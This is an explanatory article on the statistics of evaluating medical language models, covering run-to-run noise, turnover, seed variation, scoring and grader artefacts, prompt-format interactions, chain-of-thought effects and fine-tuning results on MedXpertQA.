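Two runs of the old configuration disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new one with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two baselines from the expected turnover between old and new leaves exactly (p − q)². So if turnover is 10% between two old runs, 12% between two new runs, and 16% between an old run and a new one, about 5 points of that 16% are due to a real shift in the model's probabilities. The typical shift per item is then √0.05, or about 22 percentage points.

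Run-to-run variation can add to turnover, but it doesn't push net change up or down. If the old and new configurations are equally good, chance turns as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, on average. The variation does make net change less precise, but McNemar's test on single runs already allows for that, so Configuration B's significant loss of accuracy doesn't depend on a repeat run. Interpreting its turnover requires one, because an unknown part of the 15.6% could have appeared without any fine-tuning.

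Medical studies often lack this baseline. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies of models that recommend cancer treatments. Only nine had tested whether a model gave the same response to a repeated query, and only three fully reported settings such as temperature. In one study of 362 breast cancer patients, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeated queries. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has since been superseded several times, was consistent every time. Konzmann and colleagues suggest that stability varies substantially between models, but the two studies also differed in their patients and questions, so the difference in consistency can't be attributed to the models.

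*Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three open models on invented emergency cases with a neutral prompt and 20 slight rewordings. By the last stage of a case, the model's preferred action differed between the reworded and neutral prompts in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and the general instructions. But the models ran at a temperature of 0.2, so these percentages include any differences that would have appeared between two runs of the neutral prompt.

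A considerable share of a measured difference could come from the measurement itself. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs, even at settings chosen for maximum repeatability.

### What averaging can reduce

Repeating every question several times and averaging the marks makes the result more precise, up to a point. Wang separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Data noise arises because the test contains one set of questions and not another, equally good set. For a comparison of two configurations with k runs of each on n questions,

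SE = √((D + P / k) / n)

D is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two configurations. P is the variance that the runs add. More runs reduce only P, while more questions reduce both.

For a test of 500 questions with D = 0.04 and P = 0.16, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points with one run, 1.3 with four and 1.0 with sixteen. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 0.9. A single run on 2,000 questions would also give 1.0, with a quarter as many model calls as sixteen runs on 500. But in the triage case a senior nurse must label each new message, so extra runs may still be cheaper.

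These numbers are realistic. Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, and that on MATH500 the standard error from the questions is typically less than half the standard error from the runs. For two models trained from the same checkpoint, it was about a sixth of the standard error from the runs.

Even if a model always answers a given question the same way, its score depends on which questions are in the test. In Wang's example, two such models score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

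An average can also hide what a patient experiences, because the assistant reads each message only once. If the model recognises an emergency in seven runs out of ten, it will miss that patient 30% of the time, so the hospital should look at such messages individually. Taking a majority vote of several runs would help, but as Wang notes, this changes the expected score, so it is a new configuration rather than a more precise measurement of the old one.

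### Chance in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adds its own randomness. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples. Two training runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 language tasks, changing only the random seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the five versions averaged 85% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two versions typically gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the average was 68%, the standard deviation 2.8 points and the disagreement 20.9%. Both tasks have only two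 possible answers, so whenever two versions disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. A tester who compared two of the WiC versions could attribute the 21% of answers that changed to a better method rather than to the seed.

Zhou and colleagues updated all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model far smaller than current ones. The effect may be much larger or smaller for a LoRA adapter on a 27-billion-parameter model, but the study design problem is the same. Agha and Anwar trained each of their five configurations once, and they state that their uncertainty figures apply only to those checkpoints.

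Suppose accuracy varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two single training runs would then have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and gaps of up to 2.8 points would be unremarkable. The four configurations that stayed close to the parent differ from one another by less than one point, so a different seed might well have put them in another order. Adding test questions or answers per question would not resolve this uncertainty, because it would only measure the same checkpoints more precisely. A claim about a training method requires several runs per method, so that differences between methods can be compared with the spread between seeds.

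A hospital that wants to deploy one finished checkpoint only needs to test that checkpoint and can ignore what other seeds might have produced. If it retrains the model every quarter, it needs to test each new version, even when the training procedure hasn't changed.

### Stable but wrong

A model may give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 (all since superseded) a table of statistical results for a set of genes and asked them to select genes by stated rules. Each model did each task ten times. The correct selection came from DESeq2, a standard statistics program.

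In one task, the models had to pick the top 20 genes from borderline cases. Each of the three models returned the same selection in all ten of its runs. Gemini's selection matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's shared only about five genes with it, and Claude's shared none. In a separate ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. The test used a single dataset, so the results don't establish a general ranking of the models. They do show why 100% consistency in a study of tumour boards can't replace a comparison with the right treatment. Averaging the runs doesn't help either, because it doesn't remove an error that is the same in every run.

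### Misread and unfinished answers

A scoring program has to find a model's answer in the response before marking it. Agha and Anwar's program looked for a phrase that announces the final choice. The parent model and four of the fine-tuned versions used such a phrase in at least 90% of responses, but configuration A did so in only 12%. Configuration A also scored by far the lowest on accuracy, so the program may have misread its answers.

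Agha and Anwar tested this in two ways. If the program had picked a default option whenever it found no phrase, that option would have made up more than 32% of configuration A's answers, but the most common option made up 16%. They also drew 50 of the 2,156 responses without the phrase at random. A clinician noted which option each response endorsed without seeing the correct answer or the program's reading, and a second clinician independently did the same for 25 of them. The clinicians agreed on those 25, and the program's reading was right in all 50 cases.

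A sample of 50 cannot rule out an error rate of up to 7%, or about 150 misread responses. But configuration A answered 413 fewer questions correctly than its parent, so misreading can explain at most part of the loss. The audit also found a real change in behaviour, with configuration A choosing the first option in 16.0% of its answers, compared with 10.6% for the parent.

Limits on response length can also affect a measured difference. Agha and Anwar capped responses at 8,192 tokens. The parent reached this limit on 5.4% of questions and configuration D on 18.0%. Of the questions the parent had answered correctly, configuration D missed 45.9% when its response hit the limit and 17.4% when it didn't. When Agha and Anwar excluded questions on which either model hit the limit, configuration D's turnover fell from 18.2% to 14.5%, close to that of the other three versions near the parent.

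Neither figure is simply correct. The questions left out are not a random sample, since models probably write longest on the hardest ones. If the hospital's own system cuts off responses at the same length, its staff will see the unfinished answers, so the 18.2% describes what they would experience. If the limit existed only to save computing time during the test, it is better to repeat the test with a higher limit, as Agha and Anwar acknowledge.

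Dropping invalid responses can make a change look like an improvement. Harada asked for answers in a fixed, machine-readable format and compared two responses only if both were valid. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B, adding instructions meant to stabilise the output slightly reduced the average difference between prompts, from 0.243 to 0.234 on a scale where 0 means identical. But the share of invalid responses at the last stage of the cases rose from 26.7% to 39.9%, and the number of usable comparisons fell from 758 to 489 out of 1,080. The average may have fallen only because the remaining cases were easier. A tester should report invalid responses separately and also show the result with each one counted as a failure.

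A valid response can still be scored in more than one way. Google's Gemma 3 12B had to name its preferred action and give a probability for every action on the list. At the last stage of the cases, under the ordinary instructions, it gave the action it named the highest probability only 39% of the time. A program that scores the named action would therefore often record a different decision from one that scores the probabilities.

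### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Many studies have found that trivial changes to a prompt cause large swings in accuracy, of up to 76% according to ICLR Blogposts, from details such as spacing, capital letters and bracket style. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this variation comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, wording each question in 12 ways.

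The clearest case was Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. A common way to score such tests is to take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Hua and colleagues instead let the models write out their answers and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compare them with the correct ones, Gemma-2's standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across wordings, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

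The improvement doesn't require a language model as grader. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and its scores had about the same small spread as Gemini's. The larger spread therefore came from the crude scoring rules rather than from automatic scoring in general.

But individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. Hua and colleagues also had people mark 50 questions from each set under all 12 wordings, using one model per set. At least one wording changed whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions, and on 48% in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, according to human markers who had no trouble with unusual phrasing. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take these results as evidence that wording has minimal impact.

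These percentages count every question on which the result changed at least once across 12 wordings, so they are higher than the turnover between two wordings. When one wording's result differs from the other eleven, 11 of the 66 possible pairs of wordings disagree, compared with 36 when the results split evenly. The average turnover between two wordings must therefore lie between 4.5% and 15%. Numerical variation may account for some of this turnover, although the models used greedy decoding.

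Riasat's gene lists also show sensitivity to the prompt, and misread phrasing can't explain it because a program could compare the gene names exactly. Riasat asked for a top 20 in two slightly different ways. Gemini's two lists shared only about three genes, GPT-5.2's shared 17, and Claude's were identical. Repeating either prompt gave highly stable lists, so chance can't explain Gemini's change. However, one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other effect size, and a model that follows instructions closely might reasonably choose different genes.

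Hua and colleagues' argument holds for many of the large swings in average accuracy, particularly in multiple-choice tests scored without looking at a written answer. But rewording a prompt may still change which questions a model gets right.

### Language models as graders

Hua and colleagues use a second language model to grade answers, and that model can make mistakes or grade the same answer differently on another run. This mattered little in their test. Each model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was nearly the same whether GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash graded it, and the human markers mostly agreed with the automatic grades. But those tasks had short answers and a known solution.

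Shergadwala studied a harder kind of grading, using two simulated human resources tools, one that wrote performance reviews and one that wrote career statements. Four grader models repeatedly checked whether the texts followed their instructions, answering yes or no and giving a reason. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons often didn't. For rules that involved counting, such as word limits, the most common reason appeared in as few as 19% of runs, because the graders kept stating different counts. For judgments of tone and style, it appeared in 35% to 83% of runs. It exceeded 90% only for rules about specific items in the text.

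The 19% is partly due to strict measurement, since Shergadwala treats counts of 155 and 156 words as two different reasons. Small counting errors don't affect the verdict when a text is far below the limit, but they would start to matter if a new prompt made the texts long enough to approach it. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for everything that can be counted or checked exactly.

Repeated verdicts can also agree and still be wrong. The greatest danger for a before-and-after test is a grader that is consistently harsher on one version's style. Suppose both versions of a model answer 80% of questions correctly. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 2% of the correct answers in the old style and 10% in the new style, which is more cautious and wordy. Measured accuracy then falls from 78.4% to 72.0%, a drop of 6.4 points, although true accuracy hasn't changed. Using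 the same grader for both versions, as McKinney and colleagues advise, doesn't prevent this error.

Random grading errors mostly inflate turnover. If a grader randomly mismarks 5% of answers, two gradings of identical answers will disagree on 9.5% of them. The tester can avoid some of this by automatically giving word-for-word identical answers the same mark.

To find out how a grader treats the two styles, people need to mark a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version produced each one. The sample needs to include items whose marks stayed the same as well as those whose marks changed, which count as losses and gains. Checking only the changed items would catch false changes but miss every real change that the grader failed to notice.

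## When does the same prompt change help one model and harm another?

In Bahaaeldin and colleagues' radiology experiment at University Hospital Bonn, accuracy with a fixed answer format was 23 points lower for GPT-5-Thinking and 13 points higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in grading may account for part of either change. The published results are better suited to testing whether the format's effect differed between the two models than to measuring its effect on either one.

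An independent radiologist wrote the 100 request forms, half for CT and half for MRI, modelling them on real requests and keeping the usual abbreviations, typing errors and missing details. For each request, a model had to choose the type of scan, the body region, the contrast phase (whether and when to take images after injecting a contrast agent) and the urgency. In the free version, it could answer in its own words, while in the fixed version it had to fill in a machine-readable form with preset options, including 31 body regions and three levels of urgency. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the free version, then the fixed version.

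| Model | Scan type | Body region | Contrast phase | Urgency | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 100 → 95 | 100 → 85 | 95 → 78 | 80 → 82 | 76 → 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 → 98 | 98 → 99 | 87 → 95 | 72 → 69 | 53 → 66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 → 95 | 94 → 90 | 88 → 85 | 54 → 57 | 41 → 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 → 97 | 97 → 93 | 86 → 72 | 51 → 61 | 40 → 41 |
| MedGemma 27B | 87 → 77 | 88 → 88 | 73 → 64 | 67 → 73 | 31 → 34 |

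For comparison, a third-year radiology resident got all four choices right on 80% of the requests. GPT-5-Thinking came close to that in free wording but not in the fixed format.

The format changed the three open models' overall scores by at most three points, but some of their scores on individual tasks changed more. MedGemma became 10 points worse at choosing the scan type and 6 points better at judging urgency, while gpt-oss-120b improved by 10 points on urgency and fell by 14 on contrast phase. The contrast-phase figures warrant some caution because the published confidence intervals imply about 200 judgments per model in free wording and only 100 in the fixed format.

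### How to test for an interaction

Bahaaeldin and colleagues count a difference as relevant only if the two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. GPT-5-Thinking's fall in overall score counts, because its interval went from 67–83% to 43–63%. Gemini's rise doesn't, because its intervals of 43–63% and 56–75% overlap. This rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test. If both results have the same standard error, the rule is met only when the p value is below about 0.006.

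A significant effect in GPT-5-Thinking and a nonsignificant one in Gemini don't show that the format affects the two models differently. Suppose a new prompt raises model A's accuracy by 10 points and model B's by 5, each with a standard error of 4. Only A's gain is significant. But the difference between the gains is 5 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, so the prompt could easily have the same effect on both. Testing each model separately can also miss a difference. If A gains 7 points and B loses 7, with the same standard errors, neither change is significant, but the 14-point difference between them is.

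An interaction is a difference between models in the effect of the same change, so the test has to use that difference directly:

interaction = (after − before for model A) − (after − before for model B)

For Gemini and GPT-5-Thinking this is (66 − 53) − (53 − 76) = 36 points. Treating the four percentages as independent gives

SE = √((0.76 × 0.24 + 0.53 × 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.47 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 100) = 0.095

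or 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 55 points, and the p value is about 0.0002.

The four percentages aren't independent, because both models answered the same requests. An analyst with the individual answers could calculate a paired standard error from the difference between the two models' changes on each request. The published percentages aren't enough for that calculation, but they do show that the standard error can't exceed about 17 points, however the correct answers overlap. The 36-point difference is still 2.1 times that maximum.

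Comparing only the largest fall and the largest rise among five models also exaggerates the contrast. A single test of whether the format had the same effect on all five avoids this problem and gives a p value of about 0.003 if the results are independent. Bahaaeldin and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe their study as exploratory, but their figures support an interaction between format and model.

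The grading could have created the interaction only if it favoured GPT-5-Thinking's free-text answers over Gemini's. Radiologists judged all the free-text answers, but for the fixed format they only decided which departures from an exact match were acceptable (a wrong urgency level never was). If this made the free-text scores 10 points too generous for both models, GPT-5-Thinking's true fall would be 13 points and Gemini's true rise 23, but the gap between the two changes would still be 36 points. The grading could have favoured GPT-5-Thinking if, for example, that model's free text described body regions in looser terms that a radiologist would readily accept.

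The fixed format also combined two changes, a machine-readable layout and a list of preset options, so the study can't separate their effects. The comparison with the open models is even less direct, because software prevented those three from producing any output that broke the format, while GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini received only an instruction, through their ordinary chat websites. Bahaaeldin and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, letting a model answer freely and then using a second prompt to convert the answer into the required format.

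### Giving the model a professional role

Many prompts begin by assigning the model a role. *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026) tested the sentence "You are an experienced endodontist" on four models. Vital pulp therapy aims to keep the living tissue inside a damaged tooth, and an endodontist specialises in treating that tissue. The three dentists turned a European guideline into 26 yes-or-no questions. Two operators put each question to every model three times a day for three days, with and without the role, which produced 3,744 answers. The analyses use only one operator's answers, 234 per model and prompt.

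A false positive here means accepting a statement that the guideline rejects, and a false negative means rejecting one that the guideline supports. Each cell shows the result without the role first, then with the role.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | False positives (of 126) | False negatives (of 108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9 → 91.0 | 19 → 20 | 0 → 1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.6 → 91.9 | 14 → 15 | 1 → 5 |
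| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0 → 96.5 | 13 → 8 | 1 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4 → 94.4 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 11 |

DeepSeek's accuracy rose when the prompt included the role, while Gemini's fell. DeepSeek made fewer false positives, which are errors that could lead a dentist to preserve tissue in a tooth that needs a root canal. Gemini made more false negatives, which could lead to unnecessary root canals.

Güngör Us and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to test for an interaction, meaning that the prompt change affected some language models differently from others. It compares odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, because a few points matter more when accuracy is close to 100%. Gemini's three-point drop more than doubled its errors, from 6 to 13. The p value for the interaction was 0.079, and none of the four models changed significantly on its own, so the opposite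 changes in DeepSeek and Gemini could be due to chance. They could also be real, because the study had little power to detect an interaction, as Güngör Us and colleagues acknowledge.

The evidence looks stronger if we compare only those two models, with a p value of about 0.014 by a rough calculation from the published intervals. But four models form six pairs, and this pair stands out only because its results are the furthest apart. A Bonferroni correction for six comparisons raises the p value to about 0.08.

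The rankings could mislead in the same way. Gemini was significantly more accurate than GPT-5 without the role, and DeepSeek was significantly more accurate than both GPT-5 and GPT-4o with it. Each of these tests compares models under one prompt, and none compares the effects of the role, so they don't show that the role changed which model is best.

The main limitation is that there were only 26 questions. The analysis includes nine answers to each question from each model under each prompt, so Gemini's seven additional false negatives could all come from a single question.

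Drift during the test probably doesn't explain the results. Neither the day nor the time of day had a detectable effect on accuracy, and the odds of a correct answer on the third day were 1.19 times those on the first (p = 0.56). This describes the average over three days, so individual answers may still have varied.

### Step-by-step instructions and worked examples

Prompt guides often recommend asking a model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) or showing it a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested both on the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, using 4,183 questions from MedMCQA.

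| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only, answer with a letter | 47.6% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 41.9% |
| Three solved examples | 35.7% |
| Three solved examples and step-by-step instruction | 40.8% |

The step-by-step instruction lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 5.7 points, and the examples lowered it by 11.9. With the examples in the prompt, MedGemma chose option A for 76% of the questions, although A was correct for only 32%. The effect of the step-by-step instruction also depended on the examples. It lowered accuracy without them but raised it by 5.1 points with them. A team that tests one sentence of a prompt and later rewrites the rest can't assume that the sentence will still have the same effect.

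The loss from step-by-step reasoning may be partly an artefact of how the answers were scored. Sadanandan and Behzadan cut responses off at 256 tokens and used a program that took the first valid letter as the answer. In one of their examples, MedGemma discusses the options in order, starting with A, and is cut off before reaching a conclusion, so its answer is recorded as A. They argue that unreadable answers were too rare to explain the loss, at 2.1% with step-by-step reasoning and 1.4% without. But those rates exclude responses like this one, in which the program found a letter but may have misread the answer.

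Sadanandan and Behzadan's item-by-item counts show 750 items lost and 512 gained, a turnover of 30%. This turnover figure is provisional because their full table implies accuracies of 54.1% and 48.4%, not the reported 47.6% and 41.9%. The two pairs of accuracies agree only on the net change.

Some of the lost items would matter in practice. In a question about organophosphate poisoning, MedGemma correctly named atropine as the antidote in its reasoning, but its final answer was neostigmine, which would worsen the poisoning.

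MedGemma did best, at 51.8%, when Sadanandan and Behzadan scored the probabilities it assigned to the answer options instead of a written answer. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.5% this way on 1,000 of the questions, but they report no ordinary-prompt result for it on the same test, so the size of any gain is unknown. This kind of scoring made Gemma-2's accuracy vary widely in Hua and colleagues' test, so a good result under one wording doesn't show that it would hold under another.

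A test on one model can't show whether others would react differently. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) covers 95 models, and 82 of them did worse on clinical text with step-by-step prompting. On these tasks, the models differed mainly in how much they lost. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 by 2.1 and GPT-4o by 3.5, while weaker models tended to fall further.

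The pattern doesn't hold for every clinical task. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested six models on drawing conclusions from clinical statements, and step-by-step prompting raised their average accuracy from 19.6% to 22.6%. GPT-4o-mini gained 7.8 points and DeepSeek R1 gained 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 didn't change, and OpenAI's o3 fell by half a point. The test had only 40 items, so o3's fall amounts to a fifth of one item and is no evidence of harm.

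Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, compared several tasks within the same 36 patient cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They tested a method called MedPrompt, which shows the model three solved cases with step-by-step reasoning, asks the question with the options in several orders, and combines the answers. The table shows scores with a basic prompt, then with MedPrompt using the solved cases most similar to the one being tested.

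| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses | 68.6 → 59.2 | 62.3 → 47.6 | 69.9 → 69.0 |
| Choose immediate steps | 61.8 → 58.9 | 75.3 → 74.3 | 62.2 → 74.1 |
| Choose diagnostic tests | 24.8 → 36.9 | 46.5 → 71.5 | 39.1 → 41.8 |
| Recommend treatment | 71.0 → 50.2 | 67.6 → 67.6 | 72.8 → 69.5 |

All three models improved at choosing diagnostic tests, the task on which they had started lowest. For treatment, the same method lowered GPT-4o's score by 21 points and left Gemini's unchanged. The results also depended on which solved cases were in the prompt. When Chai and Zomorrodi picked the cases at random, Llama's score for diagnostic tests rose to 62.7 instead of 41.8, and GPT-4o's score for treatment fell only to 66.1.

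These numbers are less reliable than they look because Chai and Zomorrodi had only about 8 to 25 cases left per task after setting some aside as examples, and they report no significance tests for the effects of the prompts. They also chose the examples from cases that a model had solved step by step, so the three models may have been tested on different cases.

The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model's score is the share of the correct options it selected, with no penalty for wrong ones. A model that ordered every available test would score 100%. Gemini's 25-point gain could therefore mean that it chose better tests or that it ordered more of them.

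### Small changes of wording

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models that read medical images: the general models Gemma and LLaVA, and their medical versions, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med. In one test, the models chose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" for 100 chest X-rays, half of which showed the disease. Listing "no pneumonia" first instead of second raised MedGemma's accuracy from 56% to 75% and LLaVA's from 50% to 60%, but lowered Gemma's from 56% to 52%.

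LLaVA-Med's accuracy stayed at 50% even when a prompt change reversed its answer on all 100 X-rays. Its other scores imply that it answered "no pneumonia" for every image when given two options, whichever came first. When asked only whether the image contained pneumonia, it answered yes every time.

McLaughlin and colleagues also added "Answer in one word" to the prompts and averaged the effect over four diseases. They counted any response too unclear to be a diagnosis as a refusal.

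| Model | Correct without → with (%) | Refused without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45 → 45 | 20 → 22 |
| MedGemma | 36 → 68 | 38 → 1 |
| LLaVA | 17 → 58 | 72 → 0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 47 → 52 | 11 → 0 |

Much of the improvement came from fewer refusals. Without the instruction, LLaVA was right in 61% of the cases where it gave a clear answer. With it, LLaVA always gave a clear answer and was right 58% of the time, so it hadn't become better at diagnosis. MedGemma's accuracy on clear answers did improve, from 57% to 68%. Even so, a clinic that sends unclear cases to a doctor may prefer a model that sometimes declines to answer.

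Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested the order of answer options in text questions. MedGemma changed its answer 59% of the time on average, and its accuracy fell to between 20% and 27% when the correct option moved. But in another experiment in the same paper that also reordered the options, accuracy averaged 45%. Such a large gap suggests a scoring error in one of the two experiments, so the 59% needs checking before anyone relies on it.

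Rewording can also lower every model's score. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced words with synonyms or rearranged sentences in 100 MedMCQA questions and gave them to five older models, two general and three medical. Two automatic measures compared the responses with reference answers on a 100-point scale. After rearrangement, one measure fell by 4.3 to 5.4 points across the five models. The other fell by 2.3 and 2.8 points for the general models and by 4.5 to 8.0 points for the medical ones, so the medical models may be more sensitive to such changes. However, Alkaeed reports no significance tests. Both measures also compare meaning only loosely and, as Alkaeed points out, can miss a negation.

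### Prompts written for each model

The best evidence that changing a prompt can help many models comes from tests that gave each model its own prompt. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used GEPA, an automatic method, to improve prompts for finding mistakes in clinical notes. Each note was either correct or contained one medical error.

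GEPA starts with a basic prompt and runs it on batches of training notes. A second language model receives the results, with the erroneous sentence and its correction, and rewrites the prompt. GEPA then tries the new version on separate validation notes and keeps a varied set of prompts, each of which did best on at least one of those notes. Myles and colleagues tested the chosen prompts on 925 notes that GEPA hadn't used.

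| Model | Basic prompt (%) | Optimised prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.3 | 51.4 |

GPT-5 gained 11.6 points and Qwen3-32B gained 11.2, far too much to be due to chance. Qwen3-1.7B fell 2.4 points, but that is only about one standard error, so the drop may not be real. The two smallest models scored close to what guessing would give under either prompt.

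GPT-5's accuracy also rose on notes from another source, from 57.6% to 72.9%. These were real notes from University of Washington hospitals into which annotators had inserted errors, whereas GEPA had used only notes adapted from exam questions. The improvement is therefore unlikely to depend only on quirks of the training notes.

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. With the basic prompt, Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 76% of the correct notes in the exam-based test set. The optimised prompts included instructions to accept reasonable variations in medical practice. False alarms fell sharply, but the models also missed slightly more real errors. As with the invented triage assistant, a hospital would have to decide whether the drop in false alarms justifies the extra missed errors.

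These results are compatible with the radiology experiment because the two studies changed prompts in different ways. Bahaaeldin and colleagues gave every model the same new format, while Myles and colleagues applied the same procedure to every model, which produced different prompts. The figures from Myles and colleagues don't show whether the prompt that helped GPT-5 would also help Qwen3-32B.

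### Which changes are safer?

The evidence for a mixed effect is strongest for fixed output formats, which had clearly different effects on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effects of solved examples have also varied with the model, the task and the choice of examples, but the comparisons between models are small. There is only suggestive evidence that assigning a professional role helps some models and harms others. Step-by-step instructions have mostly lowered accuracy on clinical text, though not on every clinical task.

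Prompts optimised separately for each model, and checked on cases not used in the optimisation, have mostly helped, at least for models that could already do the task better than chance. Asking the small image models for a one-word answer also raised the number of correct answers or left it unchanged, largely because the models refused less often.

All these tests are medical, and newer versions have since replaced the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models in them. GPT-5-Thinking did worse with a fixed format, but its successors could react differently. A hospital that uses two models, or replaces one with a newer version, needs to test the prompt change on each model.

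## When does fine-tuning improve a model, and when does it make it worse?

Agha and Anwar fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B for medicine in five ways, and none of the five versions beat the original on MedXpertQA's 2,450 questions. The original scored 43.76%. Four versions scored within 2.41 points of that, and the fifth, configuration A, scored 26.90%.

### Five recipes for one parent

Every version used a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the attention matrices and was trained on its data once. The recipes differed mainly in their reasoning traces, the written reasoning before the answer in a training example.

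| Configuration | Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | Retention (%) | Acquisition (%) | Turnover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short traces, some sources repeated | 26.90 | 47.2 | 11.1 | 29.3 |
| B | 74% long traces, 26% clinical cases | 41.67 | 79.9 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| C | As B, but half and half | 41.35 | 79.7 | 11.5 | 15.4 |
| D | As B, but with a stronger adapter setting | 42.20 | 77.4 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
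| E | Short traces written by experts, no extra weight | 41.67 | 80.3 | 11.6 | 15.1 |

Configuration A's training data came from nine sources, and Agha and Anwar repeated the examples from some of them to give those sources more weight. Each clinical case appeared eight times, each exercise on what a test result implies about the odds of a disease appeared five times, and each guideline text appeared three times.

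The parent model generated most of the training material for configuration B by answering a large set of questions. Agha and Anwar kept the responses that reached the right answer, favouring the longer ones. Configuration D used the same data but raised α, a factor that scales the adapter's correction to the weights, from 16 to 64.

The fine-tuned versions differed far more in how many of the parent model's correct answers they lost than in how many new ones they gained. Configuration A lost 566 and gained 153. It answered 362 fewer questions correctly than configuration B, and 350 of that difference came from losing more of the parent's correct answers. The four better versions lost far fewer, but each still changed the result on at least 15% of the questions.

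### Did configuration A forget its medicine?

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new material overwrites abilities a model already had. Configuration A's low retention looks like a clear case, since the model missed more than half of the questions its parent had answered correctly. Its median response also shrank from 3,103 tokens to 702, and it chose the first answer option 2.4 times as often as the last, compared with 1.1 times for the parent.

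But Agha and Anwar didn't find the same collapse when they ran the parent model and four of the versions on 500 questions from each of two other medical tests, MedQA and MedMCQA.

| Model | MedQA accuracy (%) | MedQA turnover (%) | MedMCQA accuracy (%) | MedMCQA turnover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 86.8 | – | 73.8 | – |
| Configuration A | 84.4 | 17.2 | 71.6 | 20.6 |
| Configuration B | 84.4 | 15.6 | 76.0 | 14.2 |
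| Configuration C | 84.4 | 16.4 | 74.6 | 14.4 |
| Configuration D | 83.8 | 15.0 | 73.4 | 16.4 |

On MedQA, configuration A scored exactly the same as configuration B and kept 89% of the parent's correct answers. If training had erased much of the parent's medical knowledge, the damage should have appeared there too. Configuration A may have learned to reason too briefly, which would hurt most on MedXpertQA's harder questions with ten options, but Agha and Anwar didn't test this.

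Configuration E also learned from short training traces and matched configuration B's accuracy, so short traces alone don't explain the loss. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The parent model typically gave shorter responses than configurations B, C and D but scored higher than all three on MedXpertQA.

Configuration B scored 2.2 points above the parent on 500 MedMCQA questions, but the 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from about −1 to +5.5 points, so the gain may be due to chance. B corrected 41 of the parent's mistakes and made 30 new ones that a hospital adopting it for the higher score would have to accept.

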